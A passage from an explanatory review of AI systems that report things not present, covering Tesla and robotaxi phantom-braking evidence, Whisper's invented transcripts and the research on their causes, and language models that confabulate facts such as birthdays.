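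NHTSA did not establish the cause of the braking. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), it told Tesla to state which target the system had detected in each incident. It also asked for the speed, duration and force of braking in 148 video clips already classed as false-positive slowdowns. A list of targets could have distinguished braking for shadows reported as vehicles from braking for real vehicles in the next lane and braking with no target at all. The closing document contains no breakdown by target and no account of what the 2022 updates changed.

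NHTSA closed the case partly because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and stated that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The agency could judge the system's effect on drivers without knowing whether a network, a sensor or a map was responsible, so the case does not prove that the cars' vision software was detecting objects that weren't there, or that Tesla had fixed this.

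### Robotaxis hit from behind

The evidence on robotaxis does include collisions. In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, Cummings and Bauchwitz examined crashes in California involving self-driving cars from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. The sample was more than 200 crashes from December 2021 to November 2023, according to *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. Much of the data came from reports that companies had to file with NHTSA.

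Cummings and Bauchwitz found that in nearly half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the proportion among human drivers' crashes. Nearly a third resulted from unexpected actions by other vehicles, such as a car backing out of a driveway. Only 10% happened because the robotaxi failed to detect an object. Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that many of the rear-end collisions were partly the robotaxi's fault, because it had braked abruptly for something that wasn't there.

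Land Line also reports that about half of the crashes involved robotaxis detecting nonexistent objects. This appears to be the same half, with the cause assumed. A rear-end collision shows that the driver behind did not stop in time, but not that the car in front braked suddenly, let alone that its software had detected an object that wasn't there.

The high proportion of rear-end collisions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful car can have a high proportion without being hit from behind more often. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. In two-vehicle crashes, others hit the Waymos from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. But such collisions made up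 20% of the Waymos' crashes and only 11% of the human drivers', because the Waymos had so few crashes of other kinds.

That comparison is based on just 13 collisions. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so it doesn't quite rule out equal rates. The comparison also covers only Waymo, whereas Cummings and Bauchwitz included two companies with much higher crash rates.

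An earlier analysis, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, against 3.6 for ordinary drivers. For the automated cars, Goodall reviewed 256 California crash reports from 2014 to 2020, including reports of very minor crashes. The rate for ordinary drivers came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 of them with cameras and other instruments in their own cars.

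Much of that gap may come from where the companies tested their cars. Drivers in business and industrial districts had a rate of 7.6, and Waymo's rate of 10.4 was not significantly higher. Goodall then separated cars that had stopped before the impact from those still moving:

| Collisions from behind, per million miles | Automated cars | Human drivers, all roads | Human drivers, business and industrial districts |
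|---|---|---|---|
| Car had stopped | 8.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Car was moving | 8.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

In comparable districts, the clear excess was among stopped cars, whereas it should appear mostly among moving cars if sudden braking were the main problem. Goodall therefore suspects that the problem is where and when automated cars stop. Observers had noted, for example, that the cars stop completely before turning right at a red light, as the law requires. A driver behind who expects the car to roll through may run into it.

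This weakens the case for phantoms but doesn't rule them out, because a car that stops for a phantom and is hit a second later counts as stopped. Cruise is also an exception to the overall pattern, since 70% of its cars that were hit by another vehicle were still moving. That is about 30 such collisions per million miles, well above the human rate even on urban roads. However, Cruise tested mainly in downtown San Francisco, where traffic may be denser than on the urban roads in the comparison data.

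The crash reports can't resolve this. Companies write the narratives, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of those sent to NHTSA were redacted, some completely. From what remained, they judged that the automated car was likely the main contributor in 13% of the 53 more serious front-to-rear crashes across all companies. In 6%, it had run into the vehicle ahead. These figures give little support to the idea that phantoms cause half of all robotaxi crashes, but if a company left a phantom out of its narrative, the robotaxi would look blameless.

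### Braking for people who are there

It is easy to mistake one cause of unexplained braking for another. In March 2025, for example, Land Line cited NHTSA's open investigation of Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, as an example of phantom braking. Two days later, Zoox filed a recall that gave a different explanation.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which covered 258 vehicles, concluded that the vehicles' hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox said that its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard".

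The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) includes a scenario in which a motorcyclist rapidly approached a Zoox vehicle from behind, when braking hard makes a collision more likely. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the other scenario, in which the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green while a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In both cases, the software reacted to real people but erred in predicting what they would do or in deciding how hard to brake. Zoox had updated the software on every affected vehicle by November 2024, and gave NHTSA data showing that the update resolved the problem.

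Prediction errors can make a vehicle brake needlessly for one road user and respond inadequately to another, even when the detector has reported both correctly. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles because the software could make a wrong prediction when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and stopped, and the robotaxi might then be unable to avoid a crash (Shepardson, 2025).

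Hard braking can injure people inside a car even without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises workplace injury records that the news site TechCrunch examined. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after braking that remains unexplained.

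Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are the most serious recent cases that might involve phantom braking, but there is too little evidence to count them. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two 2020 Model 3s that had stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. A lorry hit one in Florida at about 9.25 pm, and a pickup truck hit the other in Arizona just after 3 am. Both Tesla drivers died. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, called the crashes nearly identical.

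These two crashes differ from the complaints in PE22002, which described cars that slowed briefly but did not stop, many of them in sunshine. The crashes happened in the dark, in cars too old to be part of that investigation. A car can also stop in its lane without detecting a phantom obstacle, for example when a safety feature halts it because the driver has stopped responding. Tesla redacted the crash narratives and software versions as confidential business information, so the published reports don't show why either car stopped.

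## Speech recognition that transcribes words nobody said

A speech recogniser, like a car's detector, should report only what is in its input signal. Because it outputs text, a false output can be anything from a stray "the" to a fluent paragraph. Stray words usually come from ambiguous sound, much as an image classifier confuses two similar animals. Invented sentences are closer to a chatbot's confabulations. Experiments on the internals of OpenAI's Whisper suggest that these sentences arise when the encoder gives the decoder too little information and the decoder generates plausible text anyway.

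### Counting wrong words

Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a correct one and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone speaks ten words and the recogniser gets them all right but adds six that nobody said, the word error rate is 6/10, or 60%. A recogniser that gets six of the ten words wrong and adds nothing also scores 60%. A reader would probably notice that the second transcript is garbled, but the first reads well.

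Averaging over many recordings makes invented words even harder to notice. If one of a hundred ten-word recordings gains ten invented words, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Careless Whisper* that a reader can easily guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", while an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

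Loops, in which the recogniser writes the same words over and over, distort the rate in the other direction. One version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested, retrained for Malay, had a rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips in which it repeated a token six or more times in a row lowered the rate to 33.9%.

Word error rate divides by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a clip with no speech. Researchers instead report the share of such clips for which the recogniser returns text. That share depends on whether punctuation alone counts as text. Whisper large-v3 returned words for 61.9% of Zolkepli's silent clips and only punctuation for the rest, so its share is 61.9% if only words count and 100% if punctuation also counts.

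Invented words are harder to find in recordings that contain speech, because most errors there are small. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, ran two NVIDIA speech recognisers on about 10,000 spoken recordings, most of them distorted. Their program flagged 301 transcripts, nearly all because they shared no run of four words with the correct text. A language model classed only nine of these as fluent and off-topic. In one of the nine, the speaker said that birds "still look like a dinosaur", but the transcript described a "her" with things that look like "a diamond sword". In a typical false alarm, the middle word of a seven-word sentence was transcribed as "pay" instead of "paid", so no run of four words matched.

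### Harm from invented sentences

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings from interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper's made-up text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained extra text. After checking these by hand, they found made-up text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses made-up text that was the same both times.

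Whisper often transcribed the real speech around an invented passage accurately. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another speaker mentioned three guys who took care of them, and Whisper added that the speaker was in command of prison inmates.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, while 8% imitated a presenter, thanked viewers or gave web addresses. The researchers warn that a medical note could list drugs nobody prescribed, or that hiring software could reject a candidate over words they never said. The study classed passages by their content and did not follow what happened to any speaker.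 In an Associated Press report on Whisper's use in hospitals, carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers and researchers described similar inventions.

Whisper invented words in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers. Pauses may explain part of this difference. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. In a statistical model that included both factors, a larger share of non-vocal time significantly raised the odds of an invention, while aphasia had no clear additional effect. But pauses are a weak predictor. Among speakers with aphasia, the non-vocal share averaged 42.4% in recordings with inventions and 40.6% in those without, so Whisper must have processed most long pauses without inventing words.

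In the two original runs, 312 of the 374 transcripts of the 187 recordings contained invented text. By December 2023, only 12 of the recordings still led to any, a drop far too large to be chance. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to an update in late November.

### Inside Whisper

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper works. Software first converts each 30-second window of sound into a grid of 3,000 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds, each recording the strength of 80 frequency bands. The encoder halves the number of columns and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from across the whole window.

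The decoder gets its information through attention heads, which weight each input by its relevance to the current token and combine the results. Self-attention heads draw on the tokens the decoder has already produced, and cross-attention heads draw on the encoder's output.

Radford and colleagues also trained the decoder to use text from before the current window, hoping that context would help with unclear sound. The earlier text can help only if it is right. Using this text reduced the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised it on one of them from 4.6% to 6.2%.

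OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the transcripts that came with it. The team removed many bad transcripts, including partial and misaligned ones, but could not check them all. An early version labeled speakers with plausible names that were almost always wrong. Many training transcripts named the speaker, so the decoder learned to guess names even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. It lacked the information to name speakers correctly, just as a language model lacks the information to recall a birthday that never appears in its training text. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

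Whisper can return no text for a window of audio, but this depends on probabilities from the same decoder that generates the transcript. Near the start of each transcript, the decoder assigns a probability to a special token meaning that the window contains no speech. Radford and colleagues found this probability unreliable on its own, so Whisper's standard software discards a transcript only if the no-speech probability exceeds 60% and the average natural logarithm of the generated tokens' probabilities is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability below about 37%.

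Suppose Whisper gives the no-speech token a probability of 99% but then writes "thank you", with a probability of 50% for each token. The average log probability is −0.69, which is high enough for the software to keep the text. A stock phrase can pass this filter because the decoder assigns high probabilities to the words that continue it.

### What Whisper writes over noise

Barański and colleagues obtained 121,378 transcripts from recordings without speech, and the ten most common outputs made up over half of them. "Thank you" accounted for 24.76% and "thanks for watching" for 10.32%. Zolkepli reports similar stock phrases in other languages, such as the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

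Online videos often end with music and a caption like these. When the caption doesn't match any speech, it trains the decoder to output those words for wordless sound. This cause is statistical, because any network that fits such data well will give those phrases a substantial probability. It does not explain why the decoder so rarely outputs no text, which is also a common target in the training data, even though OpenAI used only a sample of the segments without speech.

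The sound still has some influence. "Meow" was among the 15 most common outputs in Barański and colleagues' data. But when they cut or repeated 200 sounds to standard lengths, Whisper's invented text matched its text for the original in at most 31% of cases. Whisper produced words for 52.1% of 1-second clips, 11.6% of 10-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips.

Adding noise before or after real speech can also make Whisper transcribe words nobody said. Barański and colleagues did this with 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected loops or known stock phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts with 1 second of noise and in 44.5% with 30 seconds.

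This helps explain why tests on ordinary speech collections make the problem look small. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long loops and for words written where a separate program detected no speech. He found such failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube extracts, and in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but whose makers kept only the parts with speech.

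### Recognisers that align text with audio

Many recognisers tie each piece of text to a moment in the recording. The simplest method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The encoder divides the sound into short slices, 40 milliseconds each in NVIDIA's version, and the network outputs a piece of text or a "blank" for each one. Software then merges adjacent repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". The network does not use its earlier outputs as input for later slices. A silent recording should produce only blanks.

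A transducer also moves through the recording slice by slice, but it includes a small network, the predictor, that tracks the text written so far. It therefore falls between CTC and Whisper. Whisper's decoder has no fixed link between slices and tokens and can write a whole sentence for a second of sound.

The most direct comparison gives both types of recogniser the same noise. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's CTC recogniser on the 8,732 clips of UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds up to four seconds long. Whisper returned text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. Stray punctuation counted as text, but it can't explain the gap, because Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the word "so".

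Whisper's decoder probably causes much of this difference, but the test does not isolate its effect. NVIDIA trained its recogniser on standard speech collections rather than miscellaneous captioned audio, and its network is less than a tenth the size of Whisper's. A CTC recogniser trained on badly captioned videos might also return "thanks for watching".

The results of Sayed and colleagues suggest the same. Eight of their nine fluent inventions came from the transducer, which uses the text it has already produced, and only one came from the CTC recogniser. However, nine cases are very few, and the two networks were trained on partly different data.

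Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 problem recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because they had selected those recordings for Whisper's failures. Even a closely related model often succeeds where the original fails. When Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 looped, the turbo version, which has a smaller decoder, looped on only 17.2% of them. A fair comparison would also need recordings on which the other services had failed.

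Newer recognisers from other developers also transcribe words nobody said, so the conclusion Koenecke and colleagues reached in 2024, that the problem was specific to OpenAI, no longer holds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech and not to OpenAI's Whisper model, tested recognisers built on language models by giving them recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each returned text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. A recogniser designed to pass its decoder a signal of how uncertain the sound was returned text for 4.5%.

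### Changing the decoder

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper responsible for these outputs by masking self-attention heads in large-v3's decoder, which removes their contribution, and running the noise clips again. Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the share of clips for which Whisper produced text from 99.97% to 24.10%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%, so the model kept most of its ability to recognise speech.

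The phrase "three heads" makes the failure sound more localised than it is. Each head number refers to one head in every layer, so the three numbers cover 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads, and heads with the same number in different layers have no built-in connection. Wang and colleagues also chose the heads using the same clips on which they measured the improvement, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

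They then retrained those heads on 105 hours of sound without speech, with an empty transcript as the right answer. The share of noise clips that produced text fell to 15.51%, and the word error rate on clear speech was almost unchanged at 2.19%. When they retrained the entire decoder in the same way, the share fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate reached 100%, which is what a recogniser scores if it returns nothing. Retraining only the heads is informative about the mechanism because the model could still transcribe speech correctly.

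Loops depend on a different part of the decoder. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that made Whisper repeat itself. They reran each one, replacing one component's output with its output from a recording that caused no loop. Replacing a single cross-attention head, number 13 in layer 18, stopped 78.1% of the loops. Changing the self-attention or the other parts of a layer had no measurable effect. The decoder uses cross-attention to read the encoder's output, so a loop may occur when the decoder stops tracking its position in the recording. Invented sentences responded to changes in self-attention, which suggests that the two failures involve at least partly different computations, even though Barański and colleagues count both as hallucinations.

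A more recent method targets the decoder's internal state. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared noise clips for which Whisper wrote text with noise clips that it correctly rejected. They looked for directions in which the decoder's states differed between the two groups. If *h* is the state, written as a list of numbers, and *b* is such a direction with length 1, they replace *h* with

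*h* − *α*(*h* · *b*)*b*

With *α* = 1, this removes everything in *h* that points along *b*. For large-v3 they removed four directions at layer 28.

Across three sizes of Whisper and three noise collections, the change reduced the average share of noise clips that produced text from 31.31% to 2.44%. It also raised the share of clear speech recordings that large-v3 wrongly classified as containing no speech from 0.04% to 10.50%. When the change was applied only where Whisper's output already indicated that there might be no speech, an average of 3.74% of noise clips produced text, and the share of speech wrongly rejected fell to 2.86%.

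The method raises the no-speech probability, and the filter then discards the text. This shows that a small change in the decoder's state can make the system abstain when it should, though the decoder may still tend to generate words nobody said.

A separate speech detector can identify which parts of a recording contain speech. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used one to cut out the rest, large-v3 wrote text for an average of 5.24% of noise clips and rejected no real speech. In a test by Barański and colleagues on speech combined with noise, a good detector lowered the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. But detectors also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues report that a popular one correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

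### Changing the encoder's signals

The encoder runs before the decoder produces any text, so if the encoder's output already predicts which noises will lead to text, the failure can't lie entirely in the decoder. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, trained simple classifiers on the encoder's signals to predict which clips would produce text that passed Whisper's filter. Given one clip that did and one that did not, the classifiers for large-v3 gave the first a higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later encoder layers gave better predictions than early ones.

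They then altered those signals. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converted the signals into thousands of features, only 50 of which were active at any moment. The researchers shifted the 10 or 25 features that best predicted invented text, then converted the features back into signals and passed them on. The share of noise clips for which the model produced text fell from 72.63% to 14.11% with Whisper small and from 86.88% to 27.33% with large-v3.

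The intervention is selective only for English, where recognition got somewhat worse, whereas Chinese recognition largely collapsed. On one Chinese test, the share of wrong characters rose from 22% to 79% for Whisper small and from 9% to 60% for large-v3. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the sparse autoencoder had learned from too little Chinese, since passing the signals through it without any shift already made recognition worse.

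All three groups tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and on the same collection of clear English speech:

| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with text | Word error rate on clear English speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mask decoder heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Retrain those heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Shift encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
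| Remove decoder directions, always (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Remove decoder directions, if no speech suspected (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

The starting figures for the same model and noise differ mainly because Wang and colleagues counted any output, while the others counted only text that passed a no-speech filter.

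### Two stages of one process

One group traces the invented words to the decoder, and another finds early signs of them in the encoder. Both findings can be right, because the decoder depends on the encoder's output and a change to either can stop an invention. To learn what each contributes, researchers have to weaken one and see what kind of error follows.

Sayed and colleagues did this with NVIDIA's recognisers by skipping the last block of the encoder. The CTC recogniser mostly produced garble with traces of the real words, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed". The transducer almost always fell into loops. Skipping a block in the middle of the encoder did little harm. The judge found no fluent invention in the 354 transcripts examined across all their interventions, so losing the link to the audio was not enough to produce an invented sentence in these recognisers.

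Glazer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Whisper, feeding the decoder the output of intermediate encoder layers and skipping the later ones. The early layers mostly led to empty transcripts or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a fluent phrase that began like the recording and then departed from it. One recording began "Yes, I need repose", but given layer 26's output, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Layers 27 to 30 often led to repeated text, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts. The fluent inventions therefore appeared when the decoder had partial information rather than when it had the least.

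Glazer and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a much larger language model to the same Whisper encoder. The sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. They suspect that it comes from a collection of acted emotional speech. A different decoder on the same encoder produced a different stock phrase, which is good evidence that the decoder supplies the words.

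So the findings fit a two-stage process. The encoder's output doesn't determine what was said, or whether anyone spoke, and the decoder supplies words from its prior, as some models that describe images also do. But the intermediate signals in these experiments are unlike any the decoders received in training, so ordinary noise may not have quite the same effect.

An experiment by Glazer and colleagues suggests that Whisper's encoder, which processes the audio, contains expectations about what people are likely to say, as the decoder does. They made 700 artificial recordings in which an unexpected word replaced a likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 cases. Disrupting parts of the encoder with signals from white noise made Whisper write the spoken word in 130 of the 153, and disrupting parts of the decoder did so in 126. The test was fairly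 lenient, because they tried many components and needed only one to succeed.

The decoder sometimes has the relevant evidence. A simple classifier separated speech from noise with 100% accuracy using Whisper's decoder states, even though Whisper had transcribed the noise as words. That would mean the information was present but did not control the output. However, the classifier read the state at the end of the transcript, when it could also reflect the text Whisper had just written, so it might only have been recognising states that follow phrases such as "thanks for watching". The speech and the noise also came from different collections, so the classifier could have relied on differences in recording quality.

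A cleaner test would keep Whisper's training data and encoder design and replace only the decoder with a CTC output. In 2022, Radford and colleagues suggested training such a model to find out how much of Whisper's robustness comes from its decoder. Running it on noise would show how much of Whisper's invented text comes from the decoder too.

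## Language models that invent facts

When a user asks a language model for the birthday of a little-known person and the model never learned it, any date it gives is a guess. It is harder to explain why the model guesses instead of abstaining, and researchers disagree about how its internal signals for unfamiliar names affect the answer. They have also found many false answers that don't come from missing facts.

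### Drawing a date

Suppose a model's training text never gives the birthday of Edna Marlowe, who ran a village library, and a user asks for the month and day. The model might assign a total probability of 95% to tokens that begin a date and 5% to tokens that begin an abstention, such as the "I" of "I don't know". Each of the twelve months gets about 8%. If the program draws "June", the model runs again and spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30. If the program then draws "14", the reply is "June 14", which had a probability of about 0.26% at the start.

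So the model can be nearly certain to give a date while giving almost no weight to any particular one.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the randomness but not the errors. Birthdays fall throughout the year, so whichever date has the highest probability will be wrong for nearly everyone. The method also doesn't reliably find the most likely date. Suppose July is the most likely month, with a total probability of 9% spread evenly over its 31 days, and January has 8%, of which 1 January has 1%. Greedy decoding picks July and then a day with a probability of 0.29%, although 1 January was more than three times as likely.

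Greedy decoding also makes the error harder to notice. With random sampling, a user who asks three times may get three different dates, as Kalai and colleagues did, and some automatic detectors look for such disagreement. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that these detectors miss a model that is consistently wrong.

If the user also asks for Marlowe's birth year, the name "Edna" is some evidence, and a model could reasonably favour the 1920s over the 2010s. This makes the guess a little more accurate and much more plausible.

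### One wrong word leads to others

Every token becomes part of the input for the next one. If the user then asks for Marlowe's star sign, the model will probably answer "Gemini", which matches the wrong date it gave earlier. A short biography could contain half a dozen false statements that all follow from one unlucky draw. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how models "snowball" incorrect information in this way, building on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent. They consider the problem especially pronounced when a model writes out its reasoning without reconsidering it.

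An early word does not completely determine what follows, though. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and forced each new reply to begin like a refusal. Only about a third of the replies ended as refusals, and in the rest the model still gave an answer.

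The opening had a larger effect in the other direction. When Kazei altered the model's internal state to prevent its usual opening on 30 questions it had refused, 77% of the replies became wrong answers. Almost none became right ones, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

### Familiar names

A model's choice between giving a date and refusing may depend on whether the name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To look for a signal of familiarity, they used sparse autoencoders, which Aparin and colleagues later applied to Whisper, to split the model's state at the end of each name into features. Across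 all four types, one feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown names. For example, the first responds to the film title "12 Angry Men" and the second to "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. If *x* is the model's state and *d* is a feature's direction, they replaced *x* with

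*x* + *αd*

and made the addition about twice as large as the state itself. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

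The autoencoders were trained on the base model, the version before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training, which teaches a model to refuse some questions, reused a signal the base model already had.

Circuit tracing in 2025 suggested how such a signal might work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates other features, which represent familiar names and known answers, and these suppress the default. Haiku then answers that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves the default in place, and Haiku replies that it can't find a record of such a person. Artificially boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport.

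This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. If birthdays work the same way, invented answers are most likely for moderately well-known people, such as a regional politician whose name was common in the training text but whose birthday never appeared. The default refusal should hold for Edna Marlowe.

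The circuit is only part of the explanation even in Haiku. The interventions needed strengths well above the features' natural values, and boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

### A signal that may not control the answer

Pushing a feature far beyond its normal range shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma 2 2B experiment to separate the two. Strong steering of the unknown-name feature again raised abstention, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown items. But when they set the feature to a high value that still occurs naturally, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With the same method, a value beyond the natural range raised abstention by 12 points.

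They also paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped the feature's value between them. Copying the value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced about 12% of the natural difference in abstention, again within the range of chance. The method did detect an effect in a control experiment, where moving a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

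This is good evidence that Ferrando and colleagues' feature does not normally determine whether Gemma abstains. It is weaker evidence against the idea that familiarity itself does. Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference between a model's states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. The Llama result may arise because other parts of the network compensate when the signal is missing from one place.

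Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. From the fifth layer onwards, Gemma 2 2B's internal state perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Pushing the state along one direction that detects invented things lowered this to about 40%, but pushing it along another that detects them about equally well increased the made-up answers.

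Norlandia is an easy case because the name sounds invented, but the model's state also separated obscure real things from common ones. As with Whisper's decoder states, reading a fact out of the network does not show that the network uses it to choose its output.

Not every model abstains by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. A question about Marlowe's birthday would lack that cue, so the model would probably give a date. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found one that reliably makes the model begin a refusal, but none that marks a confabulation. This model seems to answer by default and to confabulate when it lacks the fact.

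Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that the default depends on training after pretraining. If that is right, one language model can invent a birthday because a familiar name suppresses its default refusal, while another can invent the same birthday because nothing triggers a refusal.

### False answers about famous people

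A model can also give a false answer because it has learned a great deal about someone. The name "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which helps a model say where Obama worked but can mislead it about where he was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this error an associated hallucination. They call a false answer unassociated when it has little to do with the name, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston.

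To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. They then blocked the part of each network that carries information from the name to the end of the sentence, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

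Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. Some of that similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but it also appeared in a separate test, where they corrupted the model's representation of the name.

The difference made associated errors harder to detect and to prevent through training. Given one correct and one unassociated false answer from Llama, detectors that use internal states ranked the false one as more suspicious 86% to 93% of the time. For associated errors, they did so 48% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

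An invented birthday for Marlowe would almost certainly be an unassociated error. In the experiment, 94% of Llama's answers about the least-known subjects were unassociated errors, compared with 34% for the best-known. If a model gave a film star's wedding date as the star's birthday, the error could well be associated. A check for unfamiliar names would not prevent it, because the name is familiar and the model has learned the date, but for a different event.

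### Asking the same question in other words

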